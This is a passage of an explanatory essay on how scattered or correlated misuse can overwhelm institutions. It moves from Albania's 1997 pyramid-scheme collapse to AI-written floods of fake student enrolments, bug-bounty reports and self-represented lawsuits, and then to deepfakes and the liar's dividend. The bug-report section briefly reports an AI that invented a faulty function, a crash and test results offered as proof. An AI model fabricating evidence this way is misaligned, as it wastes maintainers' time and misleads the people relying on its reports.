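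These companies were, or became, pyramid schemes, which pay earlier depositors with money from later ones. (Strictly, they were Ponzi schemes. Members of a true pyramid scheme earn money mainly by recruiting others, as Carvajal, Monroe and colleagues (2009) explain in *Ponzi Schemes in the Caribbean*.) The largest, VEFA, owned supermarkets, a mine and a television station. Many Albanians thought such companies also profited from smuggling goods into Yugoslavia, which was under United Nations sanctions. Jarvis couldn't establish whether the companies with real businesses had ever earned enough to pay their depositors. Three others, Sude, Xhafferi and Populli, had no real investments.

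By the end, Sude was promising to double people's money in two months. Suppose a scheme makes this promise, invests nothing, and starts with 1,000 people who each deposit $100. After two months it owes them $200,000 and has $100,000, so it needs 1,000 new depositors. In month 4 it has no cash left and owes the second group $200,000, so it needs 2,000 more. The number needed keeps doubling every two months. In month 24 it would be about two million, but only 1.3 million of Albania's 3.3 million people would be left to join.

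The scheme fails as soon as deposits stop growing. If only 4,000 people join in month 8, the same number as in month 6, it collects $400,000 and owes $800,000.

Many depositors leave their money in, which delays the failure and makes it worse. Suppose people withdraw only a tenth of the $800,000. The scheme then needs 800 new depositors in month 8, but by month 10 it owes $1.6 million. If people again withdraw a tenth, it has to find $160,000. If a rumour makes everyone withdraw, it has to find the full $1.6 million, although its finances are no worse than the day before.

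### The race of 1996

The United Nations suspended its sanctions on Yugoslavia in December 1995, which ended the smuggling. A month later the big companies raised their rates to 6 percent a month, possibly because they needed new money. Rates reached 8 percent around the May parliamentary elections, and new schemes offered more. In September Populli was paying over 30 percent a month. In November Xhafferi promised to triple deposits in three months, and Sude responded by offering to double them in two.

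People sold their homes to invest. One resident told Jarvis that Tirana, the capital, smelled and sounded like a slaughterhouse that autumn, because farmers were driving their animals to market to raise money for the schemes.

By November the schemes owed $1.2 billion, almost half of Albania's GDP. A later tally in the same study, based partly on auditors' reports, gives $1.7 billion, or 64 percent. In a shorter article, *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (2000), Jarvis estimates that about two-thirds of the population invested. The longer study's tally has 1.69 million depositors, or 51 percent of the population, but probably counts some people twice because they used more than one scheme. In *Land Mines on the Road to Market Economies in Romania and Albania* (1997), Biberaj, Mueser and colleagues say only that more than half a million people lost their savings.

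### From the first default to armed disorder

Sude stopped paying on 19 November 1996, the day a visiting IMF team publicly warned Albanians about the schemes. New deposits stopped everywhere. VEFA and three other companies cut their rates to 5 percent to look more sensible, but this didn't restore confidence. Sude declared bankruptcy in January, followed soon by Gjallica, the second-largest scheme by debts. Riots broke out, especially in the southern city of Vlorë, where Gjallica was based. Security forces fought protesters there for days and then abandoned the city.

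The government froze the bank accounts of Xhafferi and Populli, which held $250 million, and later returned the money to depositors. It left the largest companies alone, and VEFA kept advertising on television during the worst of the violence. In early March the government resigned. Rioters in the south and supporters of President Sali Berisha in the north looted the armouries, and almost a million weapons disappeared. Armed groups emptied the prisons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 1997* (1998), 15 of the country's 36 district courts were completely destroyed.

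An Italian-led multinational force arrived in April. The opposition won elections in June, and Berisha resigned in July.

Jarvis puts the death toll at about 2,000. The State Department gives an unofficial estimate of more than 2,000 for the first half of 1997, while Jacobin's *How Neoliberal Shock Therapy Brought Albania to the Brink of Civil War* (2022) gives 1,500. The State Department attributes most deaths to accidents with looted guns and grenades, and many others to revenge, blood feuds and gang fights. The fraud led to these deaths mainly because the state lost control of its weapons, not because police shot protesters.

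### Correlated and scattered losses

The state broke down partly because the losses were correlated, so a great many people lost money at once. Losses that hit different people at different times and for different reasons can add up to the same total.

Imagine a village of 100 families, each of which loses its savings once in ten years. If the losses are scattered, about ten families need help in any year and 90 can lend them something. If all 100 families lose their savings in the same week, nobody in the village can help. Cortés, Santamaría and Vargas (2013), in *Income Shocks and Crime*, note that informal insurance of this kind can't protect people from a shock to the whole community. (They add that households often fail to protect themselves even from losses of their own.)

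Correlated losses also make protest easier. The people of Vlorë had the same grievance in the same week and could blame the same company and government. The police faced riots in several cities at once, and many officers had presumably lost money too.

But correlation can't be the whole explanation, because Romania had a similar collapse and its state survived. Caritas, a scheme based in the city of Cluj, promised people eight times their money within three to four months. It stopped paying in the autumn of 1993, after two to four million Romanians had invested, but the upheaval that observers had feared didn't happen.

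| | Albania, 1996–97 | Romania, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the schemes relative to GDP | 45–64% | About 1.5–5% |
| Investors relative to population | About 50–65% | About 9–17% |
| What people put in | Often homes, livestock or life savings | On average, less than two months' pay |
| Political support | National government; opposition silent | Mayor of Cluj; much of the press hostile |
| Result | Government fell, armed disorder | No upheaval |

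Biberaj and colleagues think that few Caritas investors suffered crippling losses, and that for many the scheme may have been a form of gambling. In Albania, by contrast, an estimated 700,000 people had come to depend on interest from the schemes. Caritas's founder also spent months trying to revive it, which may have lessened the shock by keeping investors hopeful.

The pattern of unrest within Albania also suggests that the size of people's losses mattered. Xhafferi had by far the most depositors, almost 1.2 million, but owed them an average of only $250, about a third of a year's average income. Gjallica owed its 82,000 depositors about $6,000 each, or eight years' income, and its collapse set off the first wave of violence. The government lost control first in the south, where people had invested most. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Vlorë was also a smuggling base, and an early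 riot took place at a football ground linked to Xhafferi.

### Why people blamed the state

Albanians had good reason to think that their leaders backed the schemes. Several companies gave money to the ruling Democratic Party's 1996 campaign. That November, as the first schemes were failing, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament accepted medals from VEFA. Berisha defended the companies when people suggested that some of them were laundering money for the Italian Mafia.

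Since September 1995, the governor of the central bank had been urging the government to investigate the schemes. He believed they were breaking a new banking law, but the chief prosecutor disagreed and the justice ministry wouldn't give an opinion. The finance minister first warned the public in October 1996. Even then, the government distinguished "pure" pyramid schemes from companies with real investments, which made VEFA and Gjallica look safe. It also set up a committee to investigate, but the committee never met.

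Auditors estimated that Gjallica took in more than 80 percent of its deposits during 1996, so the government could have protected most of the victims' money by closing it when the central bank first raised the alarm. But closing a popular scheme is politically dangerous. According to a 2010 article in the IMF's magazine, Finance & Development, investors may blame a government that shuts a scheme down, while one that waits may be criticized for not acting sooner.

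The Albanian state was also weak before the schemes failed. Many people believed that the ruling party had rigged the May 1996 elections, and Berisha's government had weakened the army with a purge. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)* (1997) described state institutions as "hollowed out" by corruption and organised crime. This partly fits Kasirzadeh's idea that a shock does more damage to a weakened society, but here the fraud was mainly a large shock, and much of the weakness had other causes.

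Albania and Romania differed in nearly all of these factors, so comparing the two countries can't establish which mattered most. Colombia provides a more detailed test of the role of institutions. In November 2008 its government closed a network of Ponzi schemes. *Ponzi Schemes and the Financial Sector* (Hofstetter, Mejía and colleagues, 2018) reports that the two main schemes had 533,560 investors, 80 percent of whom lost money. Investments in the two schemes amounted to 1.2 percent of GDP. Riots and violent protests followed in 13 cities, but the state kept control.

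Cortés and colleagues compared crime before and after the closures in districts that had hosted schemes and in similar districts that hadn't. Muggings, burglaries and thefts from shops rose more in the districts with schemes, but the closures had no significant effect on murder or terrorism. In the later version of the study, *Economic shocks and crime* (2016), crime rose only where courts and policing were relatively weak and people had little access to small loans. A sudden loss of savings therefore seems to do less damage to public order where people can borrow and the police are effective.

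### A small economic effect

The economy suffered much less than the state did. Jarvis concludes that the direct economic effects of the schemes appear to have been limited. Output fell by about 7 percent in 1997, mostly because the disorder interrupted production, and grew by about 8 percent in 1998. (Albania's statistics were poor, so all these figures are rough.)

Much of the money had moved from some Albanians to others. Part of what depositors thought they had lost had never existed, since some $200 million of VEFA's debts of about $450 million was unpaid interest. The schemes had kept large sums in the state banks, but strict lending limits had stopped the banks from using this money to lend more, so there was no lending boom to reverse. The government also refused to compensate depositors from the budget, which would have been ruinously expensive.

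A planner who looked only at the expected effect on GDP would therefore have badly underestimated the danger. The money had gone to other people in Albania, which did little to help families that had sold their houses to invest.

### Could unconnected scams do the same?

A large number of unconnected scams would resemble the Albanian schemes in some ways. They would have many victims, who might blame the government for failing to protect them, especially if officials had taken bribes from the scammers.

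But the losses would be scattered. Suppose unconnected fraudsters had taken the same $1.2 billion from 1.7 million Albanians over 20 years. That would be about 1,600 victims a week, each with a different story and culprit. The yearly loss would be about 2 percent of GDP, which is still four times the share that Americans lose to online scams on the highest estimate above. It would cause a great deal of misery, but half the country would not discover in a single week that its savings were gone. The government would have years to improve policing, and people would have time to become more suspicious.

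Events after the collapse support the view that timing matters. Jarvis notes that the violence came when regular payments suddenly stopped. By the end of 1998, most depositors had received nothing for two years, but few were still protesting. When the authorities jailed the head of VEFA, the leading English-language newspaper reported it on page 5.

Albania is weaker evidence about aggregate misuse than the number of victims suggests, because a few companies committed the fraud and their failures were so closely linked that they amounted to something like a single event. Unconnected scams could become more like this if they set off a common crisis, such as fraud losses at one large bank leading its customers to withdraw their savings all at once. Most of the damage would then come from the bank run, and a government could limit it by guaranteeing deposits, even if it couldn't stop the scams.

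## Colleges, bug-report programmes and courts flooded with fake or machine-written submissions

The Albanian state broke down after about half the population had put money into failing schemes. An institution can also stop working properly if it receives more applications, reports or lawsuits than its staff can read, even if hardly anyone loses money. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped accepting stories because it was receiving so many written by AI. Submissions had reached five times their usual number, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026).

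The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) that many institutions relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much people sent them. A short story might take weeks to write, and a lawsuit required some legal knowledge, so few people submitted either on a whim. AI removes most of the sender's work, but somebody still has to read the result. Newspapers, academic journals, legislators and employers are all getting more text than they can handle.

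Rich people could always hire someone to polish a job application or a letter to a politician, and well-funded scientists could pay for help with their English. AI now offers this help to nearly everyone. Schneier and Sanders welcome that, and they don't conclude that institutions should keep AI-written text out. They object to fraud, such as a lobbyist who writes many letters and passes them off as the views of different citizens. But honest letters take time to read too, so an institution can receive more than it can read even if nobody cheats.

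### Why a nearly full office slows down

The simplest model of a queue shows how sensitive waiting times are. If an office can handle a certain number of cases a day and receives fewer than that, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in days, is:

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

For an office that can handle 100 cases a day, the formula gives these results:

| Cases arriving per day | Average time in the office | Average number of cases in the office |
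|---:|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps growing | Grows by about 10 a day |

In an eight-hour working day, 0.05 days is 24 minutes. Arrivals rise by less than a quarter between the first row and the third, but the average time becomes 20 times as long. Above 100 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit.

Cases arrive unevenly, so some have to wait even when the office has spare capacity overall. Staff with nothing to do on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon. The benefits office described earlier kept up with exactly 100 applications a day only because they arrived at a perfectly steady rate. If they arrived at random, its backlog would keep growing, though slowly.

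The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, that the time each one takes also varies randomly (most are quick and a few are very slow), and that a single clerk takes them in order. It also assumes that nobody gives up and leaves, and that the rates of arrival and processing stay the same for long enough that the queue stabilises. Real institutions break these assumptions. A fraud ring may send hundreds of applications in one night, which makes waits longer. Some honest applicants give up, which shortens the queue but leaves them without what they applied for. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a small increase can matter than for predicting the wait at a particular office.

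Spare capacity also determines how fast an office recovers. Suppose a burst of fakes leaves 1,000 cases unread at an office that can process 100 a day. If the office normally receives 80 cases a day, it can clear 20 extra ones a day and catch up in 50 working days. If it normally receives 95, it can clear only 5 extra a day and needs 200 working days.

### Fake students in California

California's community colleges admit almost anyone who meets basic requirements, and they teach many courses online. Because tuition is low, more of each student's grant or loan goes to the student as cash. A fraudster can apply under a false or stolen identity, enrol in an online course, hand in enough homework to look like a real student and collect the money.

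In 2024 the colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments (Lurye, 2025, *California woman enrolled in college by scammers using AI to collect $9,000*). The education news organisation EdSource reports that at least 31 percent of that year's applicants were fraudulent. Criminals stole at least $11.1 million that the colleges couldn't recover. That is about $50 per suspected fake enrolment, far less than a typical grant or loan, so most of the fake students probably never got any money.

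A fake student who gets no money can still take a real student's place. Heather Brady, a San Francisco woman who had lost her job, tried to sign up for a class at the city's community college and found every class full. When she got a place several weeks later, the professor apologised and said the college was struggling with fraudulent applications. Fraudsters had also taken out a loan of more than $9,000 in her name at another college. Staff at Golden West College were delighted when so many classes filled up in 2023, but then realised that many of the students weren't real.

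AI can't be the main reason for the fake applicants to California's community colleges. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed but after the pandemic had moved classes online, the office that runs the college system suspected that about 20 percent of applicants were fake. The figure was 34 percent in spring 2025, according to CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*. Even if AI caused the whole increase, it would account for 14 of the 34 percentage points.

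In college enrolment fraud, chatbots are most obviously useful for doing the homework. Wayne Chaw discovered that someone had enrolled in an energy management course under his name and was submitting assignments, probably with a chatbot's help. But many applications to the Los Angeles colleges use real names, birth dates and addresses that criminals have probably stolen or found in leaked data, and CalMatters reports that real people are behind some of the more sophisticated scams. In San Diego, a suspicious applicant appeared on a video call with an identity card that matched their face, while their internet address jumped between Nairobi and Virginia. Nobody has counted how many of the fraudsters use AI, or how many could have committed the fraud without it.

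### Catching the fakes

The colleges also use AI to detect fraud. One tool, from the software company N2N, looks for patterns such as phone numbers shared by several applicants, or students who sign up for both accounting and jewellery-making. When two colleges near San Jose tested it, it caught twice as many fraudsters as their existing system. By September 2025, about 80 of the state's colleges were using it or about to start.

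Reported losses have since fallen. Fraudsters took about $6.5 million in federal and state aid in the first three months of 2025. In May 2026, CalMatters reported losses of about $1.8 million for that spring. The Sacramento district suspected 64 percent of its applications were fraudulent in early 2025, but about 12 percent by spring 2026.

These figures cover only the fraud that colleges detect. A fraudster who fools everyone is counted as a real student, so recorded losses would also fall if fraudsters had become better at hiding. Teachers at Golden West provide a partial check, because they can notice fake students whom the software misses. They used to find 10 to 15 in some classes, and now find two or three at most. But a fake student who submits good homework written by a chatbot might fool the teacher too.

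People also disagree about how much fraud the new defences have prevented. The US Department of Education says it prevented more than $171 million in fraud in California. N2N's chief executive says there is "no basis" for that number and estimates that his company's software has prevented more than $34 million since summer 2025. The department wants credit for its policy and the company wants to sell software, so neither is neutral. Any estimate depends on guessing how many blocked applicants would have collected money.

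Identity checks make applying harder for real applicants. The colleges' governing board voted for them in 2025, but by May 2026 only about half of students were completing them, partly because verifying the identity of students under 18 is complicated. The checks were due to become compulsory on 1 July. The board had also considered an application fee of up to $10, which would have cost someone sending 1,000 fake applications up to $10,000. Officials dropped the idea as fraud declined.

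It is unclear how many real students the defences have kept out. In the first round of using the AI tool, the two colleges removed about 1,000 suspected fraudsters and heard no complaints. The lack of complaints is encouraging, but a real student who was wrongly removed might give up rather than complain. The California State Auditor's *2025-119 California Community Colleges* sets out the scope of an audit, due in autumn 2026, that covers this question and the displacement of real students.

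The problem continues. In November 2026, O'Connor and McWhinney reported in *Enrollment 'Fraud Ring' Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* that a college district near San Diego had moved some online classes into classrooms because of a suspected fraud ring. The change should stop fraudsters in other countries, but it may also exclude students who work during the day or look after children.

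### Reports of software flaws

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers to report flaws that attackers could exploit. These programmes are especially vulnerable to AI-written reports because a report costs little to produce and may earn thousands of dollars. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes a security company's estimate of how much more it costs to check findings than to generate them. An AI scan of one large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time.

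Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. He explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that curl's seven-person security team was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025, and that each could take from hours to several days to assess. Many reports at that time were nonsense. In one, an AI had invented the faulty function, the crash and the test results offered as proof.

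The curl project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. It had concluded that money gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The software company Nextcloud suspended its own programme in April. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs such programmes for other companies, more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality.

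Bugcrowd's larger competitor HackerOne had a different experience. Its submissions rose by 76 percent in a year to a record in March 2026, but the share confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25 percent. For every 1,000 reports that companies had received a year earlier, they now received 1,760. These included about 440 real flaws, up from 250, and about 1,320 reports to reject, up from 750.

They haven't kept up with the repairs. HackerOne (2026), in its *Security Research Report 2026*, found that the average time to resolve a flaw fell from 135 days to 62 in two years, while the number of valid reports still awaiting a fix rose by 131 percent. In terms of the queue, capacity grew, but arrivals grew faster. The average may also look better than it should if it leaves out the reports that are still waiting. (HackerOne sells services that help with such backlogs, so it has a reason to publicise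 them.)

### When the reports are good

At curl, nonsense reports largely disappeared within a few months. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that about 15 or 16 percent of reports now identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and that many of the others found ordinary bugs. Ending payments may have helped, since Bugcrowd's clients were still paying in March and still getting mostly false reports. But AI models were also improving over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to ending payments.

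The better reports made the overload worse. By May 2026, curl was getting more than one a day, and during a bad stretch in October about ten a day. The team can dismiss an invented crash once it recognises the pattern, but it has to investigate a plausible one. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, wrote that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. When people advised him to ignore AI-written reports, he replied in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that doing so would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws.

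The curl team had signed up for an Anthropic service that scans important free software for flaws, and in November they received an email listing 45 reported vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it warned about. Almost two weeks later, the team still hadn't fixed 11 of the bugs.

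In response, curl has required researchers since 26 October 2026 to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg calls this a survival measure in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). He admits it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The project has also limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time.

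Other organisations are trying to make bad reports less rewarding to submit or cheaper to assess. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks researchers for a working demonstration of the flaw and changes the rewards for minor findings. The software company Elastic built an AI agent that assesses reports for $2 each, compared with roughly $36 of labour per finding in Stenberg's example. The agent agrees with Elastic's staff 85 percent of the time, according to Kakavas in *Agents vs. agents*. It is probably accurate enough to decide which reports staff should read first, but if it rejected reports by itself, it might discard one that describes a dangerous flaw.

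*Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) points out that after a flaw is found, developers must still write a fix, test it on every supported version and get it to users, and argues that AI has done little to speed up these steps. Stenberg's experience is slightly more encouraging, since some of Anthropic's 45 reports came with fixes that were almost exactly right, though most needed human work. Rushing a fix is also dangerous. In spring 2026, developers fixed a serious flaw in Linux and accidentally created another. AI doesn't seem to have found either flaw, but more reports would put developers under more pressure to hurry.

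### Lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts have unusually good records of who files lawsuits. For two decades, people without lawyers filed about 11 percent of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy found that this share rose to 14.5 percent in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of these cases grew from an average of about 23,000 a year to more than 41,000.

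*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise across 2.8 million cases, from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release to an average of 16.94 percent afterwards. The share had been almost flat for years, then began to climb by about 3 percentage points a year, with no clear jump at the release itself, as one would expect if people gradually learned to use a new tool.

Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent from early 2026. It wrongly flagged one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Self-represented cases rose mostly in fields such as civil rights, where much of the work is telling a clear story, and hardly at all in fields such as patents. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) likewise found small increases where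 lawyers are cheap or easy to get, and a fall in appeals over social security benefits, where the law caps representatives' fees.

Shah and Levy acknowledge that none of this proves AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes economic hardship as an alternative explanation, since people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. It also points to the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people. The response warns that AI detectors often fail on paraphrased text and wrongly flag writing by people whose first language isn't English.

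The debt explanation doesn't fit the data well. If more people were being sued over debts, the number of defendants without lawyers should have risen, but it fell slightly while the number of plaintiffs nearly doubled. The cuts to federal agencies could explain some of the increase in 2025, but not the rise in fiscal 2024, which ended before Trump returned to office. Hardship could still have pushed more plaintiffs to sue without a lawyer. AI probably caused a substantial part of the increase, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

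### Have the courts slowed down?

By fiscal 2025, the courts were receiving about 14 percent more civil cases a year than before AI, and self-represented cases made up 59 percent of the growth. In the simple queue, the same percentage increase would raise arrivals from 80 a day to about 91 and roughly double the average time. If the office had started at 95 a day, that increase would make its backlog grow without limit.

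The courts haven't slowed down noticeably. About the same share of cases end within 180 days as before the pandemic, whether or not the parties have lawyers. But each case involves more work. Courts list every document and decision in a case on a docket. By spring 2025, self-represented cases were adding 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, because there were more cases and each one generated 38 percent more entries.

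Judges and their staff must be working harder, spending less time on each entry or using better tools, but the records don't show which. If they are spending less time, the quality of decisions may suffer long before waiting times change. Congress decides how many federal judges there are, so courts can't hire more, and they can't close to new submissions as Clarkesworld did. Plaintiffs already have to pay $405 to file a case, which evidently didn't prevent the increase.

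AI has so far made it easier to sue but not to win. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than others, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. This may be because people whose cases are too weak to interest a lawyer are especially likely to turn to a chatbot, rather than because AI made the cases worse. Even before AI, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

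Weak cases also cost defendants money. A small business may have to pay its lawyers thousands of dollars to get rid of a case that took an evening to write. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that one law firm found a 49 percent rise in self-represented employment lawsuits in 2025.

### How much of this is misuse?

Enrolling fake students is clearly misuse, because the fraudsters intend to steal. Some of the invented bug reports are misuse too. But Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse excludes incompetence, and many of the worst reports seem to come from people who believed what a chatbot told them. Ross McKerchar, a security chief quoted by Computing, says AI agents sometimes mislead even the experienced researchers who use them.

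Much of the rest is legitimate. Zhong, a software manager who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, told Law360 that AI was "a game changer" because it allowed him to file lawsuits (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely than others to come from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, so a few serial litigants can't have filed most of them. Georgetown Law objects to describing such people as a burden on the courts. Their cases do add to the courts' work, but courts exist to hear them.

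A court that counted every AI-written complaint as an attack would therefore greatly overestimate misuse and choose the wrong remedies. Prosecution may deter a fraud ring, and requiring a working demonstration can stop a careless bug hunter. Neither helps a court handle a surge in honest lawsuits, which calls for simpler procedures or more staff. Some judges have tried to restrict the use of AI. FindLaw reports that one in Ohio forbids any use of it in his cases, which would affect Zhong as much as someone with a frivolous claim.

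### Failure, adaptation and closed doors

Some programmes failed, at least for a while. Nextcloud's bug bounty stopped, and Clarkesworld closed to new stories before reopening with a way to filter out AI-written work. The colleges and courts kept working, although some students couldn't get into their classes. The colleges adapted fastest, probably because they could buy software that checked applications much faster than their staff could. Curl's team has relied mostly on working longer hours, which it can't keep increasing.

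Institutions often adapted in ways that made it harder for strangers to get in. Colleges require identity documents, and bug bounty programmes require more proof. Schneier and Sanders expect that publishers who want only human writing will have to limit submissions to authors they trust. That will hardly affect an established novelist, but an unknown one may never get a reading. The new barriers aren't necessarily worse than the old one, since the effort of writing also kept out many people who had something worthwhile to send. But they exclude different people, and few institutions are measuring who those people are.

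There is little evidence so far that the floods have left these institutions more vulnerable to a later shock. Curl may be the most worrying case, because a report of a dangerous flaw could arrive in the same week as 70 minor ones, when the people who have to fix it are already exhausted. As of May 2026, though, curl hadn't published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, so its team had not yet faced that situation.

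## Fake media and public trust

Fake applications harm a college by using up its staff's time, while fake videos, recordings and documents might harm institutions by making people unsure what to believe. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, years of disinformation leave people too distrustful to restore order together after the blackout. One fake may do very little, so the question is whether many together lower trust in true information and in the newspapers, courts and governments that provide it.

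Suppose someone uses AI to make a deepfake, a realistic fake recording, of a mayor taking a bribe. Some voters believe it. Others find out that it is fake and start to dismiss genuine recordings as well. A year later a genuine recording shows another mayor taking a bribe, and she keeps her job by saying that AI made it. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage she gains the liar's dividend. It requires only that people know convincing fakes exist, even if nobody believes one.

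False belief can fall while excessive doubt rises. If a city warns voters about deepfakes, fewer of them may believe a fake recording, but more may dismiss a real one. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, similarly distinguishes actual deepfakes, which spread false beliefs, from suspected ones, which encourage people to reject true information.

### The fake Obama video

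Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University published an early experiment on political deepfakes in 2020. They used a video that the news site BuzzFeed had made as a warning, in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Halfway through, the comedian Jordan Peele appears and reveals that he is supplying the voice.

The researchers randomly divided 2,005 people in Britain into three groups. One saw a four-second clip of the insult, another saw the first 26 seconds of the video, and the third saw the whole video, including the reveal. The researchers then asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump by that name.

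| Version | Answered "yes" | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The shortened clips deceived no more people than the full video did, but people who saw one were, on average, 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure. Unsure people also trusted news on social media less, scoring 0.175 points lower on a question with four possible answers. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate of how much a clip lowered trust by making people unsure, about 0.015 points.

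That effect is very small, and the evidence that uncertainty lowered trust is weaker than the evidence that the videos caused uncertainty, because the researchers could randomly assign the videos but not the uncertainty. They adjusted for how much people had previously trusted news on social media, but people who are easily unsure may differ in other ways too. No group saw an unrelated video, so the difference might mean that the reveal raised trust rather than that the clips lowered it.

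Whether effects this small add up depends on how long they last. Suppose the four answers are numbered 1 to 4, and someone sees two such fakes a week. If the effects never faded, trust would fall by about 1.6 points in a year, more than half the scale. If half of the accumulated loss faded every week, it would never exceed 0.06 points. Vaccari and Chadwick measured trust once, immediately after one video, so their results fit either possibility.

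### Calling a true story fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the main experiments on the liar's dividend, five studies run between February 2021 and November 2022 with a total of 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Two of the politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none was still in office or running for it.

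In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician. Others saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. In one version the politician stressed that it is hard to know what is true these days, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

When people had read about the scandal, the claim of uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a gain of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th or 58th percentile. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a claim of fakery. Even supporters of the other party became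 somewhat more favourable.

Video was much harder to explain away. In three of four tests, calling a video a deepfake did not significantly raise support. The exception was blaming opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in an experiment just after the November 2022 elections. The researchers suggest that partisan feeling was stronger then, or that more people had heard of deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22 percent in February 2021 to 8 percent in November 2022. Convincing AI video has since become much easier to make, so people may now be more willing to believe a politician who says that a real video is fake, but these experiments are too old to settle that.

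The experiments by Schiff and colleagues also don't show whether falsely calling a story fake works because fakes exist. The researchers varied what the politician said, but not how common participants thought fakes were. In one experiment, with 2,996 people, claiming that the story was fake brought more support than apologising did, by 0.10 standard deviations. But it did not clearly beat a plain denial that didn't mention fake news. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's liars may gain no more than liars always have. Alternatively, plain denials may work better than they used to because people already have fakes in mind.

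The lies reduced trust in the media by 0.12 standard deviations compared with an apology, but not compared with silence. The difference may be because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. In a further experiment, the same researchers found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain, so the gain depends partly on whether voters see a correction from someone they believe.

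### A real video and a failed coup

Doubt about genuine evidence can matter a great deal in an unstable country. In Gabon, a video meant to show that the president was healthy led some people to suspect a deepfake. A week later, part of the military attempted a coup and cited the video as one of its reasons. According to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves*, later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation.

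The coup failed, and the soldiers might have attempted it anyway. But the case fits the idea that a small shock does more damage where trust is already low. It is also evidence that doubt can spread without many fakes. When the article came out, before the 2020 US election, the security company Deeptrace Labs knew of no disinformation campaign that had used a deepfake.

### Less trust but more reading

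In a more recent experiment, Campante, Durante and colleagues tracked what people did as well as what they said (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*). They worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which employs one of them. According to the experiment's registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), randomly chosen visitors to the newspaper's website saw three pairs of pictures and guessed which picture in each pair was AI-generated. Other visitors saw pairs of real pictures and answered questions unrelated to AI.

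The guessing game raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and reduced trust in news by 0.1, including trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. Yet participants then used the newspaper's digital content more, which a survey alone would not have shown. Daily visits rose by 2.5 percent soon afterwards, and five months later 1.1 percent more subscribers had stayed. The researchers estimate that the cancellation rate fell by about a third, which implies that roughly 20 subscribers in every 1,000 left instead of 30.

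Their explanation is that a reliable source becomes more valuable when unreliable material is common. Someone who can no longer tell whether a picture on social media is real has a reason to pay for a newspaper that checks its pictures. This explanation makes sense for a large newspaper with an established reputation. A new local website might lose readers for the same reason, even if it is just as accurate.

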